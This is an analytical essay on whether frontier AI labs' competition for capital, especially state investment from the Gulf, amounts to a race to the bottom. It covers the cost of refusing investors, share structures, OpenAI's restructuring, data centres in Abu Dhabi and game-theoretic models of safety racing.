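Anthropic's decision in July 2025 to seek money from a controversial investor fits the definition of a race to the bottom fairly well. Refusing looked harmful to the company, and rivals were already accepting the money. The main harm that Dario Amodei, its CEO, admitted was the enrichment of dictators, which falls largely on people outside the company. The fourth condition is doubtful, because "substantially harder" does not mean impossible. By November 2026, demand for Anthropic's shares showed that the first condition no longer held.

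A lab in a race to the bottom should want a rule that binds everyone, because its payoff is 3 with the rule and 2 without it. Anthropic campaigned for limits on data centres and chips, but Amodei's 2026 proposals for regulation don't mention investors. He may have thought such a rule had no chance, or seen no point in offending existing shareholders. Anthropic's dislike of the money may also be too mild to make a rule worth having, in which case competition had little reluctance to override.

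Even where "race to the bottom" fits the competition for capital, it describes only how labs choose investors. Writers on AI more often use the term for safety. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) describe race dynamics as pressure to deploy systems before adequate safety testing. Competition for capital may add to that pressure by giving every lab more to spend, but a lab could test carefully or carelessly whether or not it takes Gulf money.

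Moving data centres abroad meets the first three conditions. A lab that builds only at home gives up foreign sites and the money that may come with them, and OpenAI has already undercut any standard of building only at home by working with G42 on a computing cluster in Abu Dhabi. If a foreign government seized powerful models, people far beyond the lab would be at risk. However, Anthropic has so far kept its own building programme in the United States, and in late 2026 it was worth more than OpenAI. A lab can apparently refuse to build abroad even when its rivals do, at least while it can rent enough computing power from others, some of which may be abroad.

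Data centres could also revive the original kind of race to the bottom, between governments. Loewenstein observes that company law doesn't decide where a business operates. That depends on things like labour, taxes and access to markets, and outside Delaware a company's operations matter far more to a state's economy than its charter does. A government that fears losing data centres therefore has a stronger reason to loosen its rules than most states had when competing for charters.

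A lab whose owners never objected to an investor is not in a race to the bottom, however much of the investor's money it takes. Brandeis's states were in one because they gave up limits they still believed in. The investment may still harm outsiders, and a government may still want to forbid it, just as it can forbid a factory to pollute a river whether or not the owner sees anything wrong with polluting. But there is no reason to think such a lab would welcome the rule, and the government should expect the lab to look for ways around it.

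The real industry may well contain both kinds of lab. Suppose that A has the payoffs of the first table, while B wants the investor's money. B gets 5 if it accepts alone, 4 if both accept, 3 if both refuse and 2 if it refuses alone. B accepts whatever A does, so A accepts too and gets 2. A law that made both refuse would raise A from 2 to 3 and lower B from 4 to 3. A would call the law an end to the race to the bottom, B would call it a handicap that helps its rival, and both would have a point. OpenAI and xAI, whose leaders went to the Gulf with President Trump in 2025, look more like B. But reluctant and eager labs are hard to tell apart, because both take the money, and Amodei's reluctance is on record only because someone leaked his message.

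## What it costs a lab to refuse an investor

The case for a floor assumes that a lab falls behind its rivals if it alone turns an investor away. Whether it does depends on how other investors respond. If they supply the missing money at a lower share price, the lab can still buy everything it planned to, but its owners give up a little more of the company. This is a price effect. If nobody supplies the missing money, the lab has less to spend on computing power, which is a quantity effect. People who say that a lab can't afford to refuse usually mean the quantity effect.

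### The price effect

In its May 2026 funding round, for example, Anthropic sold 6.74% of itself for $65 billion. Fortune (2026) put the company's valuation at $965 billion, or $900 billion without the new money.

Now suppose that Anthropic had barred some investors, and that the rest had agreed to supply the full $65 billion only if the prior value fell by 5%, to $855 billion:

$65 billion ÷ ($855 billion + $65 billion) = 7.07%

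The business and its bank balance would be the same as before, so the company would still be worth $965 billion. The earlier owners would simply have 0.33 percentage points less of it:

0.33% × $965 billion = about $3.2 billion

Multiplying the discount by the sum raised gives almost the same answer (5% of $65 billion is $3.25 billion), because only the new shares sell at the lower price. A lab that raises little at a time therefore loses little from the discount, however high its valuation.

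Anthropic's shareholders, including its founders and staff, would bear the $3.2 billion cost. The company's budget would not change, because it would receive $65 billion either way. It would raise less, about $61.75 billion, only if shareholders refused to sell more than 6.74% of the company.

### The quantity effect

Anthropic spent $5 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, or about $54 million a day, according to *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026). At that rate, $500 million pays for nine days of computing and $10 billion pays for six months. Without the several hundred million dollars that MGX considered investing in February 2026, Anthropic would have lost days or weeks of computing. The $100 billion or more that Dario Amodei estimated in 2025 was available in the Middle East would pay for at least five years.

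The loss can also be expressed in gigawatts, the usual measure of a data centre's size. InterCapital, an investment firm, lists an agreement under which Anthropic will pay Amazon more than $100 billion over ten years for up to five gigawatts of capacity. That is roughly $2 billion per gigawatt per year, although the real price depends on how quickly Amazon delivers. At that price, $10 billion would rent one gigawatt for five years. OpenAI and G42 are building a cluster of that size in Abu Dhabi.

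Refusing an investor leaves a lab with fewer computers only if the lab is short of money. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly see it as a competitor and have been unwilling to supply all the capacity it wants. If a lab already has more cash than it can turn into chips, another investor won't speed it up much this year.

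A shortage of capital can also affect a lab through its suppliers. Some of Anthropic's computing providers borrow to buy chips, and the prospectus warned that if lenders pull back, the promised capacity may be "delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered". Anthropic could lose capacity this way even if it had plenty of cash.

### What happened to companies that investors shunned

Economists have studied the reverse case, in which investors refuse to own certain companies. In both cases the company has fewer potential buyers for its shares, so the research gives some idea of how much refusing an investor could lower the price of a lab's shares.

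Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner (2001), in *The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior*, built a model in which "green" investors refuse to hold polluting companies. The remaining investors must then own all of the polluters' shares, which leaves each of them more exposed if those companies do badly. They accept this only at a lower share price, which means that a polluter pays more for capital. A polluter can also pay to clean up, and does so if its share price would rise by more than the clean-up costs. With realistic numbers, green investors had to control more than 20% of all funds before any polluter reformed, and at the time they controlled at most 10%.

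Hong and Kacperczyk (2009), in *The price of sin*, compared the share prices and ownership of American alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies with those of similar companies in other industries, mostly from 1965 to 2006. Institutions that answer to the public, such as pension funds and universities, tended to avoid these "sin stocks". Institutions of all kinds held about 23% of the shares in sin stocks, compared with 28% in the comparison group.

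The sin stocks were 15–20% cheaper relative to measures such as earnings and book value, and they returned 2.5–3.4% a year more to their owners. The return gap was also about 2.5% a year in Canada and seven European countries, although the statistical evidence there was weaker. *Shunned Stocks and Market States* (Han, Li and Onishchenko, 2021) revisited the study with newer data and contrasted the new result with the usual pattern, in which such gaps shrink after researchers publish them.

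Some of the sin discount has other causes. Tobacco companies faced huge lawsuits, which would make their shares cheap even if nobody objected to smoking. But when Hong and Kacperczyk left tobacco out, the extra return was still about 2.5% a year, so lawsuits don't explain the whole discount. Sin companies' debt was also about 19% higher, relative to market value, than the typical company's, which suggests that they borrowed when selling shares became expensive. A lab with fewer potential shareholders could do the same if lenders trusted it.

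In *The Impact of Impact Investing*, Berk and van Binsbergen (2025) estimated that socially conscious investors raise the cost of capital of the companies they avoid by only 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 percentage points a year. The estimate depends on how much money avoids the companies, how many companies it avoids, and how closely their shares move with the rest of the market. Less than 2% of American stock-market wealth avoided these companies, and their shares moved almost in step with the others, so other investors needed little incentive to swap one for the other. Berk and van Binsbergen also found little effect on companies' share prices or cost of capital when they entered or left a well-known social index.

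They also argue that socially conscious investors would have to make up more than 80% of the market to matter. A simple model of the same kind shows why the threshold is so high. If a fraction *q* of investors, measured by their money, avoids a company, the others each hold 1/(1 − *q*) times as much of it as they otherwise would, and the extra return they ask for is proportional to *q*/(1 − *q*):

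At *q* = 2%, *q*/(1 − *q*) = 0.02.

At *q* = 50%, *q*/(1 − *q*) = 1.

At *q* = 80%, *q*/(1 − *q*) = 4.

Increasing the excluded share of investors from 2% to 80% multiplies the effect by about 200, which would turn 0.44 basis points into a little under one percentage point. The cost of excluding investors is therefore small over most of the range and rises steeply once most of them are excluded.

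The campaign against apartheid is a real boycott with a similar outcome. In *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999) studied how markets reacted to political pressure on companies that did business in South Africa. For part of the study, they measured the market impact of ten selected political events between March 1985 and October 1986, according to TIAS's *South Africa boycott was not as (financially) effective as perceived* (2008). They found little discernible effect on the value of the companies or on South Africa's financial markets. They attributed this to how little business the companies did there, so the study doesn't show that boycotts of companies with more at stake also fail.

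The table below applies the estimates to Anthropic's May 2026 round. To convert Berk and van Binsbergen's figure into a share price, it uses Hong and Kacperczyk's assumptions that investors want a 12% return and that a company's earnings grow by 4% a year.

| Assumed fall in Anthropic's prior value | Share of the company sold | Extra cost to existing owners |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.74% | none |
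| 0.055% (from Berk and van Binsbergen) | 6.74% | about $33 million |
| 5% (the example above) | 7.07% | about $3.2 billion |
| 15% (Hong and Kacperczyk's low figure) | 7.83% | about $10.6 billion |
| 20% (Hong and Kacperczyk's high figure) | 8.28% | about $14.9 billion |

Even in the worst row, Anthropic still gets its $65 billion. If refusing an investor affected only the price, a lab could turn Gulf funds away and keep up with its rivals, though its owners would be somewhat less rich.

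### Where the comparison breaks down

Most of the research concerns shares that investors trade among themselves. When a pension fund sells its tobacco shares, the tobacco company neither gains nor loses any cash. A lab in a funding round, however, is selling new shares and needs the money. Berk and van Binsbergen accept that investors have more influence when a company is raising money, but mainly if they fund projects that others consider unprofitable. They expect plenty of other investors to fund a project that looks profitable. So anyone optimistic about a lab's business should also expect it to lose little by refusing an investor. A lab has more reason to worry if many investors doubt its prospects.

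A stock market also has very many buyers, while a private round of tens of billions of dollars has few. Three companies promised nine tenths of the money in OpenAI's March 2026 round. Drawing on earlier research, *The Price of Permission* (2026), a paper on investors who follow Islamic law, states that excluding investors raises the cost of capital if they are both large and marginal. Investors are marginal if their decision to buy or not moves the price. Gulf funds are large, but whether they are marginal changes from one round to the next.

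A lab that turns away an investor also seems to lose less than a tobacco company that investors avoid. Investors avoid tobacco companies because they disapprove of the business, and the same disapproval brings lawsuits and bad publicity. A lab that rejects a Gulf fund takes on no such stigma, and it may please some of its staff and customers.

A closer comparison is the American law of 2018 that let the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) review small foreign stakes in sensitive start-ups on national security grounds. *Should Governments Restrict Foreign Investments in Startups?* (Paine, Townsend and Xu, 2025) concludes from research on the law that it reduced the supply of capital, including from American investors. Venture investors often work together, and the restrictions disrupted those networks. This counts against the idea that domestic money simply replaces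 foreign money. However, the law affected a whole market at once. If a single lab refuses a fund, its other investors can still work with that fund elsewhere.

Paine and colleagues also describe Kateeva, an American start-up that made printers for manufacturing OLED screens. American venture capitalists funded it early on but became reluctant to pay for factories. In 2016 Kateeva raised $88 million in a round led by Chinese investors, two of them screen makers that wanted its technology. By 2019 the Chinese investors had tightened their control, and engineers and manufacturing were leaving. Kateeva probably couldn't have replaced the money if it had refused, but it lost its independence by accepting. A frontier lab is more attractive to investors than Kateeva was, but it also spends heavily on equipment long before the equipment pays for itself.

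### Anthropic in autumn 2026

Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June, which was 80% of the $141.1 billion it had raised since its founding, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026), in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*, give a total of about $132 billion because they include $19.3 billion in short-term investments. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan* gives $20.28 billion, which is correct for the end of 2025, before two very large rounds.

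The company wasn't relying on that money to cover its expenses either. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026.

The November listing brought in far more than any Gulf fund was likely to offer. Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each and eventually priced 980 million at $83. Investors often ask for more shares than they expect to get, but the nearly sevenfold demand reported in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026) still left plenty of buyers to take MGX's place. The founders sold some of the shares, so Anthropic's own proceeds, including the private sale, were about $105 billion before fees.

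The first day of trading suggests that a price effect would have mattered little. The shares closed at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). If Anthropic had sold its 956 million shares at that price instead of $83, it would have received $13.6 billion more, about four times the cost of the 5% discount in the example. Companies routinely accept a gap like this to make sure an offering sells.

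Anthropic has so much cash partly because it accepted investors such as MGX and Qatar's fund. The rounds of February and May 2026 raised $95 billion. Without those two rounds, and with everything else unchanged, the company would have had about $37 billion in June, still four times what it spent on computing in the previous six months. But suppliers would probably have promised less capacity to a company with a much smaller reserve, and the promised capacity determines how large Anthropic's models can be in later years.

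Anthropic's commitments of $900.9 billion are almost seven times its June reserve, and Mint reports a further $150 billion to $175 billion of agreements without fixed sums. Most of the money will have to come from customers or new investors. Either side can cancel the $120.5 billion agreement with SpaceX at 90 days' notice, but under most of its cloud contracts Anthropic has to pay whether or not it uses the computers. If its revenue stalled, it might need investors too urgently to be choosy. Anthropic chose to make these commitments, though, and a lab that wanted to stay free to refuse investors could make fewer of them.

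### OpenAI's autumn round

OpenAI was in a weaker position at the same moment. It had put off its listing until at least 2027, so it had to raise money from private investors. It set the price of the round itself, without a lead investor. Funds from the United Arab Emirates discussed investing as much as $10 billion together, a third of the $30 billion that OpenAI first sought, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI in US$30 billion round talks with UAE funds, BlackRock* (2026).

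Shares in AI companies then fell, and investors worried about the cost of data centres and about new obstacles to building them after the American midterm elections. OpenAI cut the round to at most $20 billion, at a lower valuation. NDTV's *OpenAI Raises $11 Billion At $1.25 Trillion Valuation* reported that it had received about $11 billion by mid-November. The Emirati group was set to be the largest backer, with a commitment of several billion dollars, according to *阿聯酋成為OpenAI新一輪集資計劃最大投資者* in the Hong Kong outlet 信報財經新聞. SoftBank and the investment firm Coatue were discussing investing a few hundred million dollars each.

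If the Emirati share is $5 billion, OpenAI would need ten or more investors of Coatue's size to replace it, in a month when it was struggling to finish the round. At the rate of its third-quarter losses, $5 billion would last about six weeks. Having to sell the same shares at a 10% discount would matter far less, since it would cost the owners about $500 million.

OpenAI could have cut its valuation further to replace the Emirati money, but its owners may have been unwilling to accept the price needed, since the first cut, of about 11%, came with a smaller round. The postponed listing may also delay the conditional part of Amazon's March commitment. OpenAI doesn't publish its accounts as Anthropic now does, so its cash position might be better than this suggests. Still, among the recent rounds, this is the one in which refusing Gulf money would most plausibly have left a lab with less to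 spend.

### Refusing the Pentagon

Anthropic's refusal of a powerful customer in early 2026 partly tests whether a lab that says no on its own loses ground. The company would not let the American military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and it wanted both limits in its contract. The Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use". Nolan (2026) recounts in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff 'gullible'* that Anthropic rejected those terms and that OpenAI accepted the phrase in its own deal within hours. If the argument for a floor is right, this is how we should expect a rival to act.

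Anthropic lost the contract, and the Trump administration also announced that it would remove the company from all federal systems. The Pentagon named it a supply chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said at first that every military contractor would have to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic, which could have seriously damaged its ordinary business. Amodei replied that the law covered only the use of Claude within Pentagon contracts, and Anthropic said it would sue.

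OpenAI's gain from the deal was less clear than it first looked. Many of its employees had signed open letters backing Anthropic's limits. OpenAI admitted that the deal had seemed "sloppy and opportunistic" and renegotiated it to add restrictions on intelligence agencies.

Anthropic's later results show no sign of a large loss. Third-quarter revenue was 47% higher than second-quarter revenue, which must have been more than double that of the first quarter, when the dispute broke out. The number of customers worth at least $100,000 a year rose from about 1,500 at the end of 2025 to 11,900 at the end of September. Some may have come because they admired Anthropic's stand, but many came for its programming tool, Claude Code, and the totals don't separate the two groups. Investors weren't put off either, since the company's valuation more than doubled between February and May.

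The dispute shows that a fast-growing lab can survive refusing one important customer, even a vindictive one. It is weaker evidence about refusing an investor, because a lab can replace lost revenue one customer at a time but has to close a funding round within weeks. In one respect, though, the Pentagon was a harsher test than a Gulf fund would be, because an ordinary investor can't order a lab's other customers to leave after the lab declines its offer.

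### When refusal costs much or little

The cost of refusing depends mostly on the moment. The table sets out four rounds and the 2025 plan that preceded them.

| Lab and date | State money at stake | Could others have replaced it? | Probable cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2025 | Amodei's estimate of $100B or more in the region | Uncertain, as its last round was only $3.5B | Possibly large |
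| Anthropic, Feb 2026 | MGX considered several hundred million dollars | Very likely, since demand let Anthropic triple its first target | Small |
| OpenAI, Mar 2026 | Less than $9B of $122B | Probably | Small |
| Anthropic, Nov 2026 | MGX's order, size not public | Almost certainly | Close to nothing |
| OpenAI, Nov 2026 | Several billion dollars of at most $20B | Doubtful | Large |

A lab loses little by refusing an investor if it has plenty of cash and more willing investors than it needs, or if it can't get more chips at any price. It loses a lot if the disputed fund is one of the few that will invest a large sum, if the lab is losing money quickly, or if it has signed contracts that it can only pay for by raising more. Any lab could move from one situation to the other within months. In the weeks before Anthropic's listing, possible buyers were discussing a valuation of $1.2 trillion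 to $1.3 trillion, down from $1.5 trillion. If they had stayed that cautious, the company would have had less room to be selective.

Promising never to take a fund's money costs a lab more than refusing it once. Anthropic could have excluded MGX from its November listing at almost no cost, but a permanent exclusion would also mean giving up a possible rescuer in some future year when nobody else is buying. Suppose there is a one in ten chance of such a year, and that the lab would then go without $10 billion. The promise costs it $1 billion on average, which a rich lab can easily bear. The real danger is that the whole $10 billion would be missing at once, when the lab was least able to replace it.

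## How investors' money and terms change a lab's standards

A lab that needs money too badly to turn an investor away may lower its standards for whose money it accepts. It may also give the investor rights over the company, build data centres where the investor wants them, or do less work to make its models safe. The evidence is much stronger for some of these changes than for others.

The evidence that funding changed a lab's standards is clearest for the choice of investors. Anthropic rejected Saudi money in 2024 but sought Emirati and Qatari money a year later, and Amodei told his staff that the need for capital was the reason. OpenAI gave the same reason almost as openly for a change in its legal structure. For data centres and safety work, the case that funding caused the change rests mostly on timing and inference.

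### Votes, board seats and information

Owners of voting shares help elect directors and approve large decisions such as mergers, while owners of non-voting shares get only a part of the company's value. An investor who buys a big stake in a private round may also negotiate a seat on the board, where directors choose the chief executive and see confidential plans. Another common term is information rights, which entitle the investor to regular accounts and sometimes to more information. When the investor is a foreign state, access to technical plans is the most worrying of these rights, because the state could use the plans for purposes other than making money.

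Anthropic's listing in November 2026 shows how few of these rights a lab has to give when many investors want its shares. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes of stock, only one of which the public could buy.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, 49.9% in total on most matters | Yes |
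| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on most matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

An investor who owned 4% of the Class A shares would cast only about 2% of the votes, because Class A as a whole has 49.9% of them. Selling more shares doesn't reduce the founders' voting power. Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains that their single Class F share gains weight with each new issue, so it always carries 50.1% of the votes.

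The seven founders decide by majority how to vote that share. If there is no majority, its votes generally follow the split among Class A holders, who then decide the matter. The share disappears some time after fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds it. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Class A holders would then elect the directors whom the trust doesn't choose, though only about a third of the board would face election each year. An investor's votes could therefore matter more in twenty years than they do now, and state funds can wait that long. Even then, the trust would elect most of the board.

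Anthropic's listing is evidence against the idea that competition for capital forces labs to hand over control. The company raised more money than any before it in a listing and gave the buyers almost no say. Investors in other companies have accepted similar terms. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. A lab that few investors want would probably have to offer better terms.

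This structure protects the founders from being outvoted, but it can't stop them from choosing to please an investor. The trust doesn't fully restrain them either, since Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule it.

### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and raised $137 million in cash donations. In 2019 it estimated it would need about $10 billion, so it set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control and capped investors' profits. The company's operating agreement put OpenAI's mission and charter above all else, including investors' interests, according to Not For Private Gain, a campaign by former OpenAI employees and other critics of the restructuring.

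On 27 December 2024 OpenAI (2024) wrote that it again had to raise more money than it had imagined, and that investors "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It proposed turning its for-profit company into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against those of other people and a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would own shares and run charitable projects in health care, education and science. Fortune (2024) observed that the old structure and the profit cap might have deterred some investors, although OpenAI had just raised $6.6 billion.

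SoftBank made half of a planned investment in OpenAI depend on the company changing how it divided its profits. In *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion with its partners. The first $10 billion was due in April 2025. The second payment would be up to $30 billion if OpenAI made the change by the end of the year, with a short extension allowed in some circumstances, and only $10 billion if it didn't.

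The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is headquartered, could challenge the plan because they supervise charities. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the first proposal would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, and OpenAI revised it after the two offices intervened. Both offices agreed to the new version in October 2025.

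| | Before | Plan of December 2024 | Terms of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's role | Controlled the business | Shareholder that runs charities | Appoints and removes the directors |
| Investors' profits | Capped | Ordinary shares, no cap | Ordinary shares, no cap |
| Directors' duty | Mission above all else | Balance mission, investors and others | Only the mission on safety and security, a balance elsewhere |

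The nonprofit's safety committee can also halt a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Under the memorandum signed by the California Attorney General (2025), the company needs the nonprofit's written approval to issue almost any new shares with a vote on directors, so management can't sell that right to a future investor on its own. OpenAI must give the state at least 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control.

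Critics doubt that these powers will be used. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because it had never visibly imposed its values on the business. Most of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board, and the states required only that two directors be separate within a year. The nonprofit's board can also choose to give up the controlling shares.

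The investors accepted the revised terms. SoftBank paid the last $22.5 billion of its commitment on 26 December 2025, which brought its stake to about 11%, according to its *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). SoftBank's published condition had concerned the division of profits, not the nonprofit's control. OpenAI's first plan had therefore given up more than SoftBank publicly asked for, and two state officials recovered part of what the plan gave up without costing OpenAI the investment.

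This is good evidence that the need for capital can change a lab's rules. But the investor known to have set a condition was a private Japanese company, so a limit on money from foreign governments would not have prevented the change. The attorneys general could intervene only because OpenAI had started as a charity, and they would have no similar power over a lab founded as an ordinary company.

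### Influence without votes

The soft power that Amodei worried about comes from a lab's hope of further investment. It is hard to document because a lab may avoid decisions that would annoy an investor even if the investor asks for nothing, and the lab may not record why.

Research on sovereign wealth funds offers indirect evidence. In *The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount* (2015), Bernardo Bortolotti, Veljko Fotak and William Megginson studied state funds' purchases of shares in listed companies. Share prices rose when a state fund bought in, but by less than after comparable purchases by private investors. This discount was larger when the fund took a seat on the board, and when a fund under strict government control bought a larger stake. The companies' sales growth and return on assets declined over the next three years. Bortolotti and his colleagues concluded that political influence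 reduces a company's value.

That finding doesn't transfer easily to AI labs. A price discount reflects what shareholders expect to lose, and is weak evidence of the effects on dissidents or national security. Funds may also choose companies that would have declined anyway, although the three economists tested for this and still found a discount. The study found a larger discount where funds held a board seat, and MGX isn't known to hold one at Anthropic or OpenAI.

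Private companies can also have soft power over a lab. A chapter of the Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* examines "amoral drift", the tendency of companies with a social mission to lose it, and warns that AI start-ups depend unusually heavily on scarce staff and on large technology companies. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic but also supply much of its computing power. Anthropic could replace a passive shareholder more easily than a supplier that can delay its next model, so these companies may well have more influence over it than any Gulf fund.

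### Data centres and contracts in Abu Dhabi

OpenAI's dealings in Abu Dhabi are the case that most resembles a lab making concessions to a state investor. MGX has backed the company since 2024. In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents attended the unveiling of a planned data-centre campus near Abu Dhabi. OpenAI and G42 are building its first phase, a cluster called Stargate UAE, with SoftBank and three American technology companies as partners. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (The National, October 2026) reported that the first 200 megawatts were due that year and that everything beyond the first phase existed only as plans.

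On 2 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, travelled to Abu Dhabi and signed further agreements. The Business Times' *OpenAI’s Altman travels to UAE to sign energy, investment deals* notes that OpenAI was seeking billions of dollars from Emirati state-backed investors at the time. Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi Crown Prince meets OpenAI's Sam Altman* (2026) describes four agreements:

- ADNOC, the state oil company, will use OpenAI's models across its operations.
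- The Abu Dhabi government will convert some of its regulations into a form that AI can check permit applications against, with officials making the final decisions.
- Mubadala, the sovereign wealth fund, will use the models to analyse investments.
- Inception42, a subsidiary of G42, will promote AI in Emirati government, business and education for five years.

Five days later, Al-Ittihad's *"أوبن إيه.آي" تنجز صفقة تمويل بـ11 مليار دولار* (2026) reported that OpenAI had completed the $11 billion part of its autumn round.

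Mubadala and G42 are MGX's founding partners, so the same small group of Abu Dhabi institutions invests in OpenAI, is one of its customers and is building its data centre. If OpenAI offended one of them, it could lose money through all three relationships.

The timing still doesn't prove that OpenAI traded contracts or sites for capital. OpenAI had other reasons to build in the UAE. The campus grew out of an agreement between the US and UAE governments, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), so the US government wanted it too. New data centres in the United States can wait years for a grid connection, while the UAE plans power stations together with much of the demand for them. The ADNOC contract should also earn OpenAI revenue, as a contract with any large oil company would.

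The agreements weaken the standard that Amodei wanted labs to keep on hardware. The ADNOC system will run on machines inside the UAE, and the government project already does, so copies of powerful models may sit on hardware that a Gulf government could seize or Iran could attack. In April 2026, a month after Iran struck Amazon's data centres in the UAE, an Iranian military video named Stargate as a target. The UAE has since begun redesigning the campus as several smaller, better defended sites.

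### Safety work in a race

A lab with more money can pay for more safety testing, but a lab that fears falling behind better-funded rivals may test less.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built an early model of the second effect in their 2016 paper *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI avoids disaster with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them.

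Suppose that there are two teams and that each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by *d* and chooses safety *s*. The other team can win only if it chooses a safety level below *s* − *d*:

Overtaking is worth at most about *s* − *d* to it.

Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*.

It holds back if (1 − *e*)*s* is at least *s* − *d*, which means that *s* is at most *d*/*e*.

The leader can therefore be only as careful as its lead allows. If *e* is 0.5 and the lead is 0.2, the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the lead is 0.4, the chance of disaster falls to 20%.

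The model doesn't include investors, but suppose that money adds to a team's capability. A fund that helps both teams equally leaves the lead, and so the level of safety, unchanged. If only the leader refuses the fund's money, its lead shrinks and it has to take more risk. If only the laggard refuses, the leader can be more careful. This supports Amodei's case for taking the money when a careful lab is in front. But the model assumes a single race with one winner, whereas today's labs release new models every few months and repeatedly overtake each other.

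Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a similar situation on people. They analysed the choices of 338 participants recruited online, who played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a company one step forward and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Unsafe also paid 1.4 units more per round, whatever the opponent did. After the fifth round and each later one, the game had a 20% chance of ending, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The company ahead at the end won 100 units, which the two split if they tied.

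Winners, and companies that tied, could suffer a setback that wiped out all their earnings. Its probability was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For a nine-round game with the 90% maximum, the average earnings of each player are:

Both always Safe: 9 × 1 + 50 = 59

Both always Unsafe: (9 × 2 + 50) × 0.1 = 6.8

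Both players did far better by always being safe. But a player who chose Unsafe just once against an opponent who never did would win the whole prize, with only a 10% risk of a setback. With the 10% maximum, the second line becomes 61.2, so two reckless players did slightly better than two careful ones.

The experiment did not confirm the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. Participants chose Unsafe about equally often with maximum risks of 60% and 90%, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The title's claim about falling behind comes from a later, exploratory analysis. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a participant was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. The effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). It disappeared if the participant had just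 chosen Unsafe.

The stronger result was that participants had more than 80% higher odds of choosing Unsafe after their opponent did. This applied when the two players were level and the participant had just chosen Safe. The result fits the worry that one lab's safety lapse encourages another's. The researchers caution that such associations don't prove cause and effect, because each choice depends on the whole game before it. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without competition. The risk in the game fell only on the player who chose Unsafe, whereas a dangerous AI system could harm everyone.

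If labs behave like these participants, refusing an investor could make a lab less safe, because the lab might fall behind and then cut corners to catch up. But the result for lagging players only weakly supports this argument, and no participant had to raise money.

### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Some labs' safety policies take competitors' actions into account. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, has let the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed and to acknowledge any adjustment publicly. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework treated some of its measures as recommendations for the whole industry, on the grounds that they protect society only if all relevant companies adopt similar ones.

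In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, whatever other labs did. It also turned some safeguards into recommendations for the industry. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments…if competitors are blazing ahead", as *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* recounts. Anthropic argues in the revised policy that a lab that pauses alone leaves the frontier to developers with the weakest protections.

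GovAI, an AI governance research centre, largely accepted this reasoning. It agreed that labs face a real collective action problem, noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing protection, and thought an honest limit was better than a promise nobody would keep. It also warned that many companies had modelled their policies on Anthropic's. Mowshowitz's reading of the October prospectus suggests that Anthropic's position has not changed. The company will let outside evaluators work inside it whatever its rivals do, but it won't slow its development alone.

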